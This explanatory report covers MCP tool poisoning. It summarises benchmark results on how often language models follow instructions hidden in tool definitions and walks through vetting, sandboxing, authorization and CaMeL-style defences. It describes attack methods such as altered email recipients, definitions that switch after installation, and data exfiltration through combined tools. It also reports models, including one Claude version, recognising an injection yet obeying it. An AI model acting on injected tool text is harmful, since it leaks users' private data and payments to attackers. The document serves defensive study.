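Wang and colleagues built the MCPTox benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added one poisoned tool definition to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use one of the legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. They used 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with reasoning on or off.

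The average attack success rate was 36.5%. It was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 34.3%, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning had the lowest rate, 5.1%. The most effective attacks changed a detail of the tool call, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the model chose. These succeeded 46.7% of the time, probably because the call still looks like what the user asked for.

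Reasoning made models more vulnerable. Switching it on raised the rate for Qwen3-32B from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues think the cause is better instruction-following, since a poisoned definition is also an instruction. Yet reasoning can help with other kinds of error. In the self-conditioning experiments, it protected Qwen3 models from the influence of their own earlier mistakes.

The models seldom detected the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the added text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool. The researchers did not count this as a successful attack because they were testing for a different, hidden action. If the tool's code were malicious, however, that call alone could cause harm.

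### Newer models and different frameworks

MCPTox recorded what the models tried to do but didn't check whether the action would have worked. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli actually ran the tools. They gave each agent five working tools, a folder containing a made-up secret, and a second server with poisoned definitions. A separate program stood in for the attacker and logged the data it received. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (11 frameworks for building agents, plus OpenAI's API without a framework).

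Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that gave a clear result, or 22.9%. The rates for individual models were very different:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
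| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer models did worse than its older ones, so an operator cannot assume that the latest version of a model is safer. The attacks were based on published techniques, and some models may have seen similar examples in training. A low attack success rate may therefore be a less reliable guide to how those models would handle a new attack.

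Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here, but the two tests used different attacks, surrounding tools and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of the model. Comparing rates from two benchmarks is therefore risky.

The evidence for the 2,113 successes also varied in strength. The stand-in for the attacker received the secret in 255 of them (2.8% of all clear results) and some other request in 487. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a harmful call that produced no network traffic to the attacker. Most of those calls went to a tool on the malicious server that only recorded them, so the experiment could not have confirmed a theft. The share of attacks that would have worked outside the laboratory is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

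In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model correctly described the text as a prompt injection but followed its instructions anyway. An operator searching the logs for the model's warnings would find these cases, but only after the data had leaked.

The frameworks do not deliberately check tool descriptions, and they made little difference to the overall rates. Nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nearly all resistance comes from the model. Of the other three, Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because of its rule about duplicate names, and AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, which the researchers attribute to its presenting tools to the model as code.

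Overall averages understate the framework's influence, though. Rates in the nine similar setups differed by about 10 percentage points for a typical model and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) found a much larger difference when a tool update included instructions to perform additional operations. With the same underlying model, Claude Code made the extra calls in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode made them in none of 300, although both had passed the new instructions to the model. The two studies may disagree about how much the framework matters because Shaikh and Montaruli gave every agent the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request), whereas Claude Code and OpenCode are finished products with their own prompts.

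### Seven applications compared

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues also compared seven finished applications by connecting them to a malicious server and trying four attacks on each. They called a result unsafe if the attack went through undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if the application prevented it.

| Application | Reading private files | Logging tool use | Deceptive link | Running a remote script |
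|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

That makes 16 safe results out of 28, but many had little to do with the application's own defenses. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, the files stayed private because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read them. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal that does not display clickable links. Five of the seven applications did not check tool definitions when they connected to the server.

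Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment cannot quite establish this because the applications did not all use the same model. Cursor used its default selection of several models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Cursor's poor results could come from the application, the models it selected, or both. All these products have also had a year of updates since the experiment.

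### From success rates to real harm

All of these percentages come from tests in which the researchers had already connected a malicious tool. An actual operator's risk also depends on how likely they are to connect one. If one connected server in a thousand were malicious and its attack worked 22.9% of the time, about one server in 4,400 would harm its user. Nobody knows the real share of malicious servers, and it must differ greatly between a company that connects three well-known services and a developer who tries whatever comes first in a search.

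When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict, so whether an attack works depends mostly on the particular model, framework and wording. If a model has a low rate, such as 1.5%, most of the test attacks probably fail every time and a few succeed nearly every time. An attacker who can experiment in advance will look for those few. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same attacks on every model, so their rates do not include this kind of preparation.

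Known incidents are a poor measure of how often such thefts happen, because many leave little trace. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call, and the agent never mentioned it. Someone who learns months later that a stolen password is being used may have no reason to connect the theft with a tool such as a currency converter. Apiiro's fake servers came straight from GitHub, so scanners that check packages in public registries never examined them.

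Software makers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about poisoned or altered definitions and missing input checks to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain said its library is meant to pass on a server's information unchanged, and Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expect users to connect only servers they trust. A company is unlikely to list behaviour it regards as intended among its security problems, even if somebody loses money because of it.

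Some published figures make the problem look larger than it is. Island found 7,600 malicious projects, but many of them may never have had a user, so that number doesn't measure how many victims there were. Even with a complete list of incidents, nobody could calculate how frequent they are without knowing how many agents have third-party tools connected and how often they use those tools.

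## Checking a tool before connecting it

An operator can lower the odds of connecting a malicious tool by checking each one first, and the same checks can find security flaws in legitimate tools. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025), published by the software security non-profit OWASP, covers how to find servers safely, authenticate them, sandbox them and decide who approves them. According to SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, the guide has three core principles: understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and monitor it continuously. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations that have a process for auditing code to apply the strictest version of that process to MCP servers.

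The operator has to find out who publishes the tool, whether the package is the one the publisher released, what the model will read in the definition, what the code does, what access the tool requests, and how it behaves in a trial run. The early checks take minutes and the later ones can take days, so it makes sense to do them in that order and stop at the first serious problem.

### The publisher and the directory listing

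A tool's name is weak evidence of who made it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust rests on the server's web address or its location on the computer. A careful operator finds the tool through a link on the website of the company whose service it uses, instead of searching for it by name. This takes a few minutes and helps against lookalikes such as the fake Oura server, but it doesn't help when the publisher is an unknown individual with no reputation to check.

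The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. To list a server, publishers had to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. This verified the publisher's identity but not the server's safety. If the currency converter is listed under a company's domain, the operator knows that somebody who controls the domain published it, but that person could be a thief who bought the domain or an honest developer whose code contains a mistake.

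Other directories have offered little more assurance. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular hosting sites, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, had not yet set up robust auditing. SoftwareSeni's *MCP Server Security* reports that the security firm OX Security poisoned 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces in a proof-of-concept test. Directories can tighten their rules, so an operator who wants to rely on a vendor's review should find out whether anyone examined the code, which version they examined, and whether updates go through the same review. A reviewer who only confirms the company's name and tries the tool once has not checked whether the tool is safe.

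A tool's popularity is no substitute for checking it, since attackers have faked popularity on GitHub. The NSA also notes that many popular MCP servers are no longer actively maintained, and recommends choosing supported projects where possible. Even if its publisher is trustworthy, an abandoned server may contain a known flaw that nobody will fix.

### The package

Even if the publisher is trustworthy, the operator may install the wrong package, such as one with a similar name or a copy that an attacker has altered. The simplest precaution is to copy the exact package name from the publisher's documentation. Code signing gives stronger evidence that the package is genuine. The publisher signs the package with a private key, and the operator's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the package since it was signed.

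According to a summary by the AI Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends code signing together with software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a program. The operator can look up each listed component in a database of known vulnerabilities. This is quick if the publisher provides the list, but it only finds problems that somebody has already reported. A signature proves that the holder of the key approved the package, but a dishonest developer can also sign malware.

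Some malicious packages run code during installation, so the operator should download and inspect the files before installing them. A remote server's code runs on the developer's computers, so the operator has no package to inspect. The NSA recommends running servers locally when possible, particularly when they process private data. But a malicious local server can do more damage to the operator's machine than a remote one.

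### The definition

Someone has to read the server's full reply to `tools/list` to know what the model will receive, because an approval screen may leave out part of it, as Cursor's did in Invariant Labs' demonstration. The reader should check each parameter's description as well as the tool's main one, since Shen and colleagues note that a parameter description can hold any text. Suspicious signs include instructions about other tools, requests to read files, and parameters the tool shouldn't need. Reading the definition of one converter takes a few minutes, but reading all the definitions on a server with 100 tools may take an afternoon.

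Scanners can read definitions faster than people can, but the published results are poor. Cisco's MCP Scanner, one of the best known, includes a set of YARA rules, which search text for suspicious patterns. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applied these rules to 1,871 recorded sessions with tampered MCP servers. They caught 15.9% of the sessions in which the attack took effect and raised a false alarm in 16.3% of the others. Because the two rates were so close, an alert was almost useless for judging whether an attack had taken effect.

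Malicious tools are hard to identify partly because honest developers also write instructions to the model. Cankurt, in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran three scanners on 33 local servers. Pattern matching produced 27 alerts, of which Cankurt considered 6 genuine. Eight alerts were for prompt injection, all triggered by ordinary directions such as telling the model to call one function before another. This was a small test by one reviewer, but *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found a related problem in scanners that use language models. Cisco's model-based check judged tools by their descriptions, not their code, so it labelled legitimate but powerful tools unsafe.

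Reading the definition, whether by eye or with a scanner, cannot reveal that the code does something else, such as secretly copying every amount.

### Flaws in the code of honest tools

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how often honest tools are flawed. The researchers tested open-source MCP servers by fuzzing, or running a program many times with unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they would usually miss a tool that opens a file outside its permitted folder, because the tool finishes normally. The researchers therefore used each tool's definition to work out what each input represented. If an input was a file path, for example, their program tried paths that led outside the permitted folder and recorded whether the tool accepted them. A language model chose which of 74 checks to apply, but it did not decide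 whether a tool had failed.

After 60 seconds of fuzzing per tool, with longer runs on 34 servers, the program reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 verified vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools on 118 of the 273 servers (43%).

| Vulnerability | Number |
|---|---|
| Returning hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
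| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Letting an input forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Sending requests to forbidden addresses | 7 |
| Leaking data | 5 |
| Running an input as a system command | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

More than two thirds of these are in the first and third rows, and many of those would do little damage in a simple tool, so the 43% is not the share of servers that an attacker could take over. The figure also comes from a selected group of servers. Ananto and colleagues started from a catalogue of 13,875 records, kept projects in two programming languages with at least ten stars on GitHub, and could fully test only those that worked without a login or an outside system. Many business tools need a login, and their rate could be higher or lower.

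The 343 flawed tools are 10% of the 3,405 on those servers, but many of the 3,405 never ran successfully, so the rate among tools that the researchers could test must be higher.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, studied the mistakes that lead to such flaws. They built servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency and deliberately included errors that an honest developer might make. Some had a description containing a rule about where to send data, or a recipient field that accepted any address. Others kept no useful logs or relied on the model to reject dangerous inputs. Two further mistakes were passing one tool's output to another without checks and letting text in an image determine where a message goes. Someone has to observe the data moving to confirm these two, because inspecting the code or definition is not enough.

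Fixing the other mistakes took an average of only 27 lines of code per server, and afterward the researchers' code checker found no more problems. The attack success rate then fell from 33% to 0% for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but it rose from 8% to 25% for documents. The tests were small, with 36 runs per workflow, and the servers were flawed by design, so the results don't show how common the mistakes are. But they are a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that an agent will use the server safely.

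### How reliable code scanners are

Scanners can miss most malicious tools. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 1,300 artificial malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour. The table gives the average share each scanner caught and its results for two of the behaviours.

| Scanner | All 13 behaviours | Sending the user's data to an outside address | Deleting local files |
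|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 4% | 8% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 95% | 9% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 71% | 50% |
| Bandit | 59% | 50% | 56% |
| All six together | 74% | 95% | 61% |

VirusTotal, a widely used malware service, missed every tool. Malware services work best on files that resemble known threats, and each of these tools was newly written. Cisco's scanner did very well at detecting data sent to outside addresses but badly on almost everything that stayed on the computer. An operator who knows only a scanner's average score cannot tell whether it detects the threat that matters for a particular tool.

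Using all six scanners catches more, but it also produces more false alarms, which were already frequent on harmless tools. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different MCP servers and found that existing scanners labelled 96.89% of servers risky, which is too many for the label to help anyone choose between them. When they checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often disagreed about the same servers.

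A scanner's alerts are more reliable for some kinds of problems than for others. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared one scanner's results with 414 manual labels and found that 56% of its alerts were correct. For problems visible in a single line of code, such as a dependency with no fixed version, 79–93% were correct. For problems that depended on how the program later used a value, such as whether a piece of text reached the system's command line, only 17–24% were correct. An operator with limited time could accept the single-line alerts and have a programmer investigate the others.

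Language models can read the code too, though their findings also need checking. For *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro had an AI agent examine 19,000 open-source MCP repositories, and the agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed the obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438, of which human reviewers confirmed 93. About 4% of the sampled findings were genuine, or somewhat more if the third agent wrongly discarded some. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and stronger models may be more accurate.

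Running the code reduces false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* describes a scanner that traces inputs through a program and then has an agent try to trigger each suspected flaw. The scanner raised no false alarms on a set of servers without known flaws of the kinds it looks for, but it missed types it did not cover, such as SQL injection, in which an input changes a database command. When Ananto and colleagues ran it on their 273 servers, it confirmed flaws on 11. They did not count the results on four of these servers as flaws, because the tools were meant to run whatever code or commands the user supplied. Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on what the operator thinks the tool should be allowed to do.

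Ananto and colleagues also ran four other analysers on the same servers. The six analysers, including their own program and VIPER-MCP, together flagged 206 of the 273 servers. Claude Sonnet 5, asked to review each tool, flagged 119 servers, including 71 of the 118 with verified vulnerabilities. Cisco's scanner flagged 46, including 23 of the 118. These counts may overstate how many of the verified vulnerabilities each analyser detected, because it could have flagged a vulnerable server for a different flaw.

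### The access a tool asks for

A tool's requests for access are easier to judge than its code, because the operator can compare them with the tool's purpose. A currency converter needs an amount, two currency codes and a connection to a source of exchange rates, but has no reason to read the user's documents or log in to the company's bank.

Requests for excessive access may be hidden in the setup instructions. Zhao and colleagues describe how a server's recommended settings can give it far more access than it needs, up to the computer's entire file system. Users often paste these settings into an application without understanding them. Legitimate tools can also request too much access. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub server gave it blanket permission to act for them, which could include reading and writing all their public and private repositories. A compromised tool could then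 copy private material into a public repository.

Checking what access a tool requests takes little time unless the tool offers no narrower option. The operator then has to create a separate account with fewer rights, find another tool or accept the risk. This check can't prevent a tool from misusing access it needs. A currency converter, for example, has to receive the amounts and could keep a copy.

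### A trial run in a sandbox

A trial run shows what a tool does, including behavior its documentation leaves out. The operator runs the tool in a sandbox with fake files and passwords, makes a range of calls, and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The sandbox is necessary even for tools that aren't malicious. In tests by Ananto and colleagues, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path out of its folder, a third closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and a fourth started new processes without limit.

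Records from the operating system can be much more informative than a tool's definition. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also tested detectors that used such records, on the same sessions where Cisco's rules had done badly. With false alarms limited to 5%, the three trained detectors caught between 92% and 99% of harmful sessions. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on the test data, so the detectors may do worse elsewhere.

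Even a detector that catches 94% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce mostly false alarms if harmful sessions were rare. If 100 sessions in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise 94 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about one alert in six would be correct. Someone still has to investigate each alert before rejecting a tool.

Testing a tool takes little computing time. Ananto and colleagues found 231 of their 253 vulnerabilities within a minute of fuzzing per tool, and the other 22 took about two to 70 minutes. Setting up a realistic environment takes more work. When they ran all 123 tools on one server without a working login, only one tool ever returned a successful result. The operator may need a test account, and sometimes a copy of the business system behind the tool. Repeating the trial also helps, because results vary between runs. Three identical rounds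 of fuzzing each reported around 430 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three.

Testing can't rule out that a tool behaves well only while being tested. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless definition at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. Testers can make more calls, change the computer's date and include text that resembles bank details, but they can't try every trigger an attacker might have chosen.

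### Checking the currency converter

Suppose the company finds the converter in a directory, and its developer has proved ownership of a web domain. The signature is valid, the definition mentions only amounts and currencies, and a code scanner finds nothing serious. In the sandbox, the converter contacts one exchange-rate service and opens no private files. The converter passes every security check even though it mistakenly divides by the exchange rate.

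Comparing the converter's answers with an independent source, such as the European Central Bank's published rates, would reveal the mistake. Converting the money back might not, because if the converter makes the same mistake in both directions, 2,000 euros becomes 1,818.18 dollars and then exactly 2,000 euros again.

The error is easier to spot when the test currencies differ greatly in value. If they are worth nearly the same, dividing by the exchange rate gives an answer similar to multiplying by it, and a tester might blame the difference on rounding or an old rate. At 150 yen to the dollar, 1,000 dollars should become 150,000 yen, but the faulty converter would return 6.67. A few such comparisons take less than an hour. If the developer corrects the code, the company has to repeat the checks on the new version and record which version passed.

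## Limiting what a connected tool can reach

A tool that passes every check can still turn malicious in its next version, and a model that resists known attacks may fail against a new one. So operators also limit what each tool can reach. These limits work outside the model, so they hold even if an attacker manipulates it. For example, if the operating system denies the currency converter's program access to the company's documents, no instruction to the model can give the program that access.

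*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes what can happen without such limits. In its hypothetical scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, before the agent starts work. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The converter in the invoice agent is in much the same position as that tool. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote the guidance with the NSA and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April.

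### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some tools are dangerous only in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned about agents that can access private data, read text an attacker could control, and send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the text, and the model may then collect the private data and send it out. This theft fails if the agent lacks any of the three abilities.

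Two tools that look harmless separately can together give an agent all three capabilities. An invoice reader without a network connection cannot send anything out, and a converter without access to files has no data to leak, but the model can copy text from one to the other. An operator who approves tools one at a time will miss this. It helps to record which of the three capabilities each tool has, and to review the agent's whole list whenever somebody adds a tool. An email tool can have all three by itself, since it reads private messages, receives messages from strangers and sends replies.

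The invoice agent has all three if it can look up supplier records and past payments. It reads invoices that anyone can send, and each call to the converter passes data to an outside developer.

The company could take away the private data by showing the agent one invoice at a time, without the records. A hidden instruction could then expose little more than the invoice, which its sender already has. But the agent could no longer compare an invoice with the order or notice that the company had already paid it.

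Removing the untrusted content is harder, because the agent's job is to read outsiders' invoices. The company's programmers could write their own definition for the converter, and the company could have suppliers enter their invoices in a web form with fixed fields. A field that accepts only digits can't contain a sentence addressed to the model. But suppliers who send PDF files would have to switch to the form, and any free-text field would let untrusted text back in.

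Blocking the ways data can leave is probably the least disruptive option here. A separate program could download a table of exchange rates each morning so that the converter could work without a network connection, though the rates would be up to a day old. The agent would also have to do without email and web access, so employees would have to write to suppliers about unclear invoices. The payment tool would have to fill in the reference line instead of the agent, since the recipient can read whatever is written there.

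Even then, a fraudulent invoice could lead the model to pay the wrong account, an attack that requires no private data. The payment tool therefore needs its own limits, such as refusing to pay any account that is not on the company's supplier list and capping total payments at, say, 20,000 dollars a day. The cap would also limit the loss from an honest mistake, but it would not prevent a faulty converter from causing underpayments to suppliers.

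### Credentials and MCP's authorization rules

Least privilege means giving a component only the access that its task needs. Components often get access through credentials, such as passwords and tokens. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it may use a service. Ideally, a token works for one service, permits only a few actions and expires soon, which limits what a thief can do with it. For example, a stolen token might only allow someone to read exchange rates for the next ten minutes.

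ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and a new permission check for each request. In another of its scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions it obtained at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component can use functions that should have required a new check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authorization rules when it launched in November 2024. Its 26 March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets users give a program limited access without revealing their password. The 18 June revision required clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server cannot obtain one meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 25 November revision let clients request permissions step by step (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

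Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, a client connects to a protected server as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client how to find the authorization server, which issues tokens. It should also list the permissions that the request needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the user approves the access.
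3. The authorization server returns a code. If the reply names its sender, the client must check that name before exchanging the code for a token.
4. The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server must confirm that the token names it as the intended recipient, and must not accept or pass on any other token.
5. If a later action needs more permission, the server should refuse it and name what is missing, and the client can ask for a new token.

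The check in step 3, added in July, keeps clients that deal with many servers from confusing one authorization server with another. The Model Context Protocol changelog also requires clients to keep a separate set of their own credentials for each authorization server. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have used these ideas in other software for years.

Authorization is still optional, and the rules cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP, the web's protocol. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment (the settings of the program that starts it), which may include passwords for other services. In May, the NSA criticized the previous revision for not requiring developers to make tokens expire or to replace them regularly.

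Permissions can also accumulate. When a client requests an additional permission, it should request its earlier ones again to avoid losing them. An agent on a long task may therefore end up with every permission it has needed. ASD's ACSC recommends revoking extra rights as soon as the subtask that needed them ends.

MCP's rules on who may call a tool mainly protect a server from unauthorized clients. They don't protect the invoice company from a dishonest server. A thief's converter could check every token correctly and still return a false amount. Narrow permissions are more useful when a third-party server acts on the company's own accounts. For example, a GitHub token limited to one public repository keeps a malicious server out of the private ones.

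### Sandboxes for files, programs and network traffic

A sandbox restricts what a tool's code can do, whatever credentials the tool holds. The operating system blocks the converter's program from opening a file, starting another program or contacting an address unless the operator's rules allow it. The NSA recommends existing mechanisms for this, such as AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. It also recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, which forwards requests only to approved addresses.

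The converter needs access to one exchange-rate service and no private files. A sandbox that allowed only this access would have stopped the fake crypto servers that Apiiro found from downloading their hidden payload, because it would have blocked the attackers' address.

The operator cannot put a remote server in a sandbox. Even a sandboxed local tool may send data to the wrong person through an approved address. If a currency converter's developer also runs the exchange-rate service it uses, the developer can collect data through the one connection that the sandbox permits.

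A sandbox also does not change the text the model reads, so it would have made no difference in Invariant Labs' email experiment, where the malicious tool never had to run.

### Separate agents and gateways

To stop one tool's text from influencing calls to another, the operator has to keep that text out of the context in which the model makes those calls. One way is to divide the tools among several agents. ASD's ACSC recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what they pass to each other. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that public weather tools stay apart from tools for health or financial records.

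The company could give the converter to one agent and the payment tool to another. The second agent would receive the converted amount but not the converter's definition. Because text could carry an instruction, an ordinary program should check that the first agent passes on only a number, though this check would not catch a wrong number.

A gateway is a program that forwards calls from agents to their tool servers. It can offer each agent only its approved tools and reject calls that break a rule, so administrators can set the rules in one place instead of in every application. It is also a convenient place to check versions and keep logs.

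The July revision of MCP makes some of this easier. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each HTTP request must state its method and the name of the tool in separate headers. A gateway can then block the payment tool without reading the body of the request, and the server must reject any request whose headers don't match its body. The gateway still has to read the body to enforce a limit on the payment amount.

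If the converter runs on a laptop and opens its own internet connection, that traffic bypasses the gateway, so the company needs a sandbox as well. The NSA also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still maturing, and urges caution in using them for sensitive data. It recommends scanning the company's network for unauthorized MCP servers, and adding signatures and expiry times to messages so that nobody can alter a message or resend an old one. A repeated payment request, for example, could pay an invoice twice.

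### Which layers existing products cover

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) compared 13 defences for MCP, including scanners, monitors and gateways, against 49 kinds of attack. They assigned each attack to the layer of the system that could prevent it earliest. They did not test the defences, but judged from each one's design whether it could detect, block or limit each attack.

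| Layer | Largest share of attacks that one product covers | Products that cover any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and supply chain | 100% | 9 of 13 |
| Servers and tool execution | 50% | 10 of 13 |
| Network connections | 50% | 3 of 13 |
| Model | 44% | 8 of 13 |
| Host application | 38% | 10 of 13 |
| Client software | 36% | 8 of 13 |

Fewer products protect network connections than any other layer, but ordinary web encryption, which is not among the 13, already protects many of these connections. The 50% figure for that layer is only two of four attacks. The weak coverage of the host application is more worrying, because the host turns the model's decisions into actions. None of the 13 products covers control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent's sequence of tool calls.

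The exact percentages deserve little weight because Rostamzadeh and colleagues report their findings inconsistently. They describe the registry layer both as one of the best protected and as underdefended. They also write that only one product covers any attack on network connections, although their own figures show three.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted tool results from adding steps to an agent's plan. It builds on an idea that Willison published in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but cannot call tools. Based on the description by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the invoice agent would work like this:

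1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool definitions. It writes a short Python program to read the invoice, extract the sum and account number, convert the sum and make the payment.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the invoice in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model extracts the sum and the account number.
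4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. If the program computes a new value, that value inherits the restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks this information. For example, the policy might refuse a payment unless the account number came from the supplier list.

A hidden line in the invoice cannot add a second payment to the program, but it can make the quarantined model extract the wrong account number. Only the policy in step 5 can then prevent the payment.

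CaMeL treats tool definitions as trusted because the privileged model needs them to write the program. A poisoned definition could therefore still change the program, so an operator who uses CaMeL with third-party tools has to review or rewrite their definitions.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. But in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the benchmark's banking tasks. The second result is more relevant to the invoice company, which needs those checks to protect its payments. Policies written for its own suppliers might block fewer legitimate tasks.

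### Leaks in CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL can also fail to label private information as private. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program clears a marker if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that instruction and CaMeL does not label the marker as private, so anyone who can read the marker learns that the balance is high. Automatic retries can leak data too. Each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no fact through whether a policy blocked it, and enough attempts can reveal an entire secret.

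*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, likewise found that labels that follow data but ignore a program's branches do not protect every plan. An attacker who can see the arguments of a refused call may also learn something about the private data, but in the case analysed, seeing only the tool's name was harmless.

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language that labels every value at every step. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that, roughly speaking, private inputs cannot influence what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. This proof does not protect against a policy that permits too much. With LLMbda's checks always on, their agent did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. This is only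 one set of tasks, but it is evidence that strict tracking need not halve an agent's usefulness.

Dividing work among agents creates another gap, even if CaMeL protects each of them. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and it ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outside address.

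The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. The tests used no security policies, so these figures exclude both the protection and the drawbacks of the checks in step 5.

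Other successors address different weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes filtering the user's first prompt, which the original design trusts, and checking riskier tasks more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

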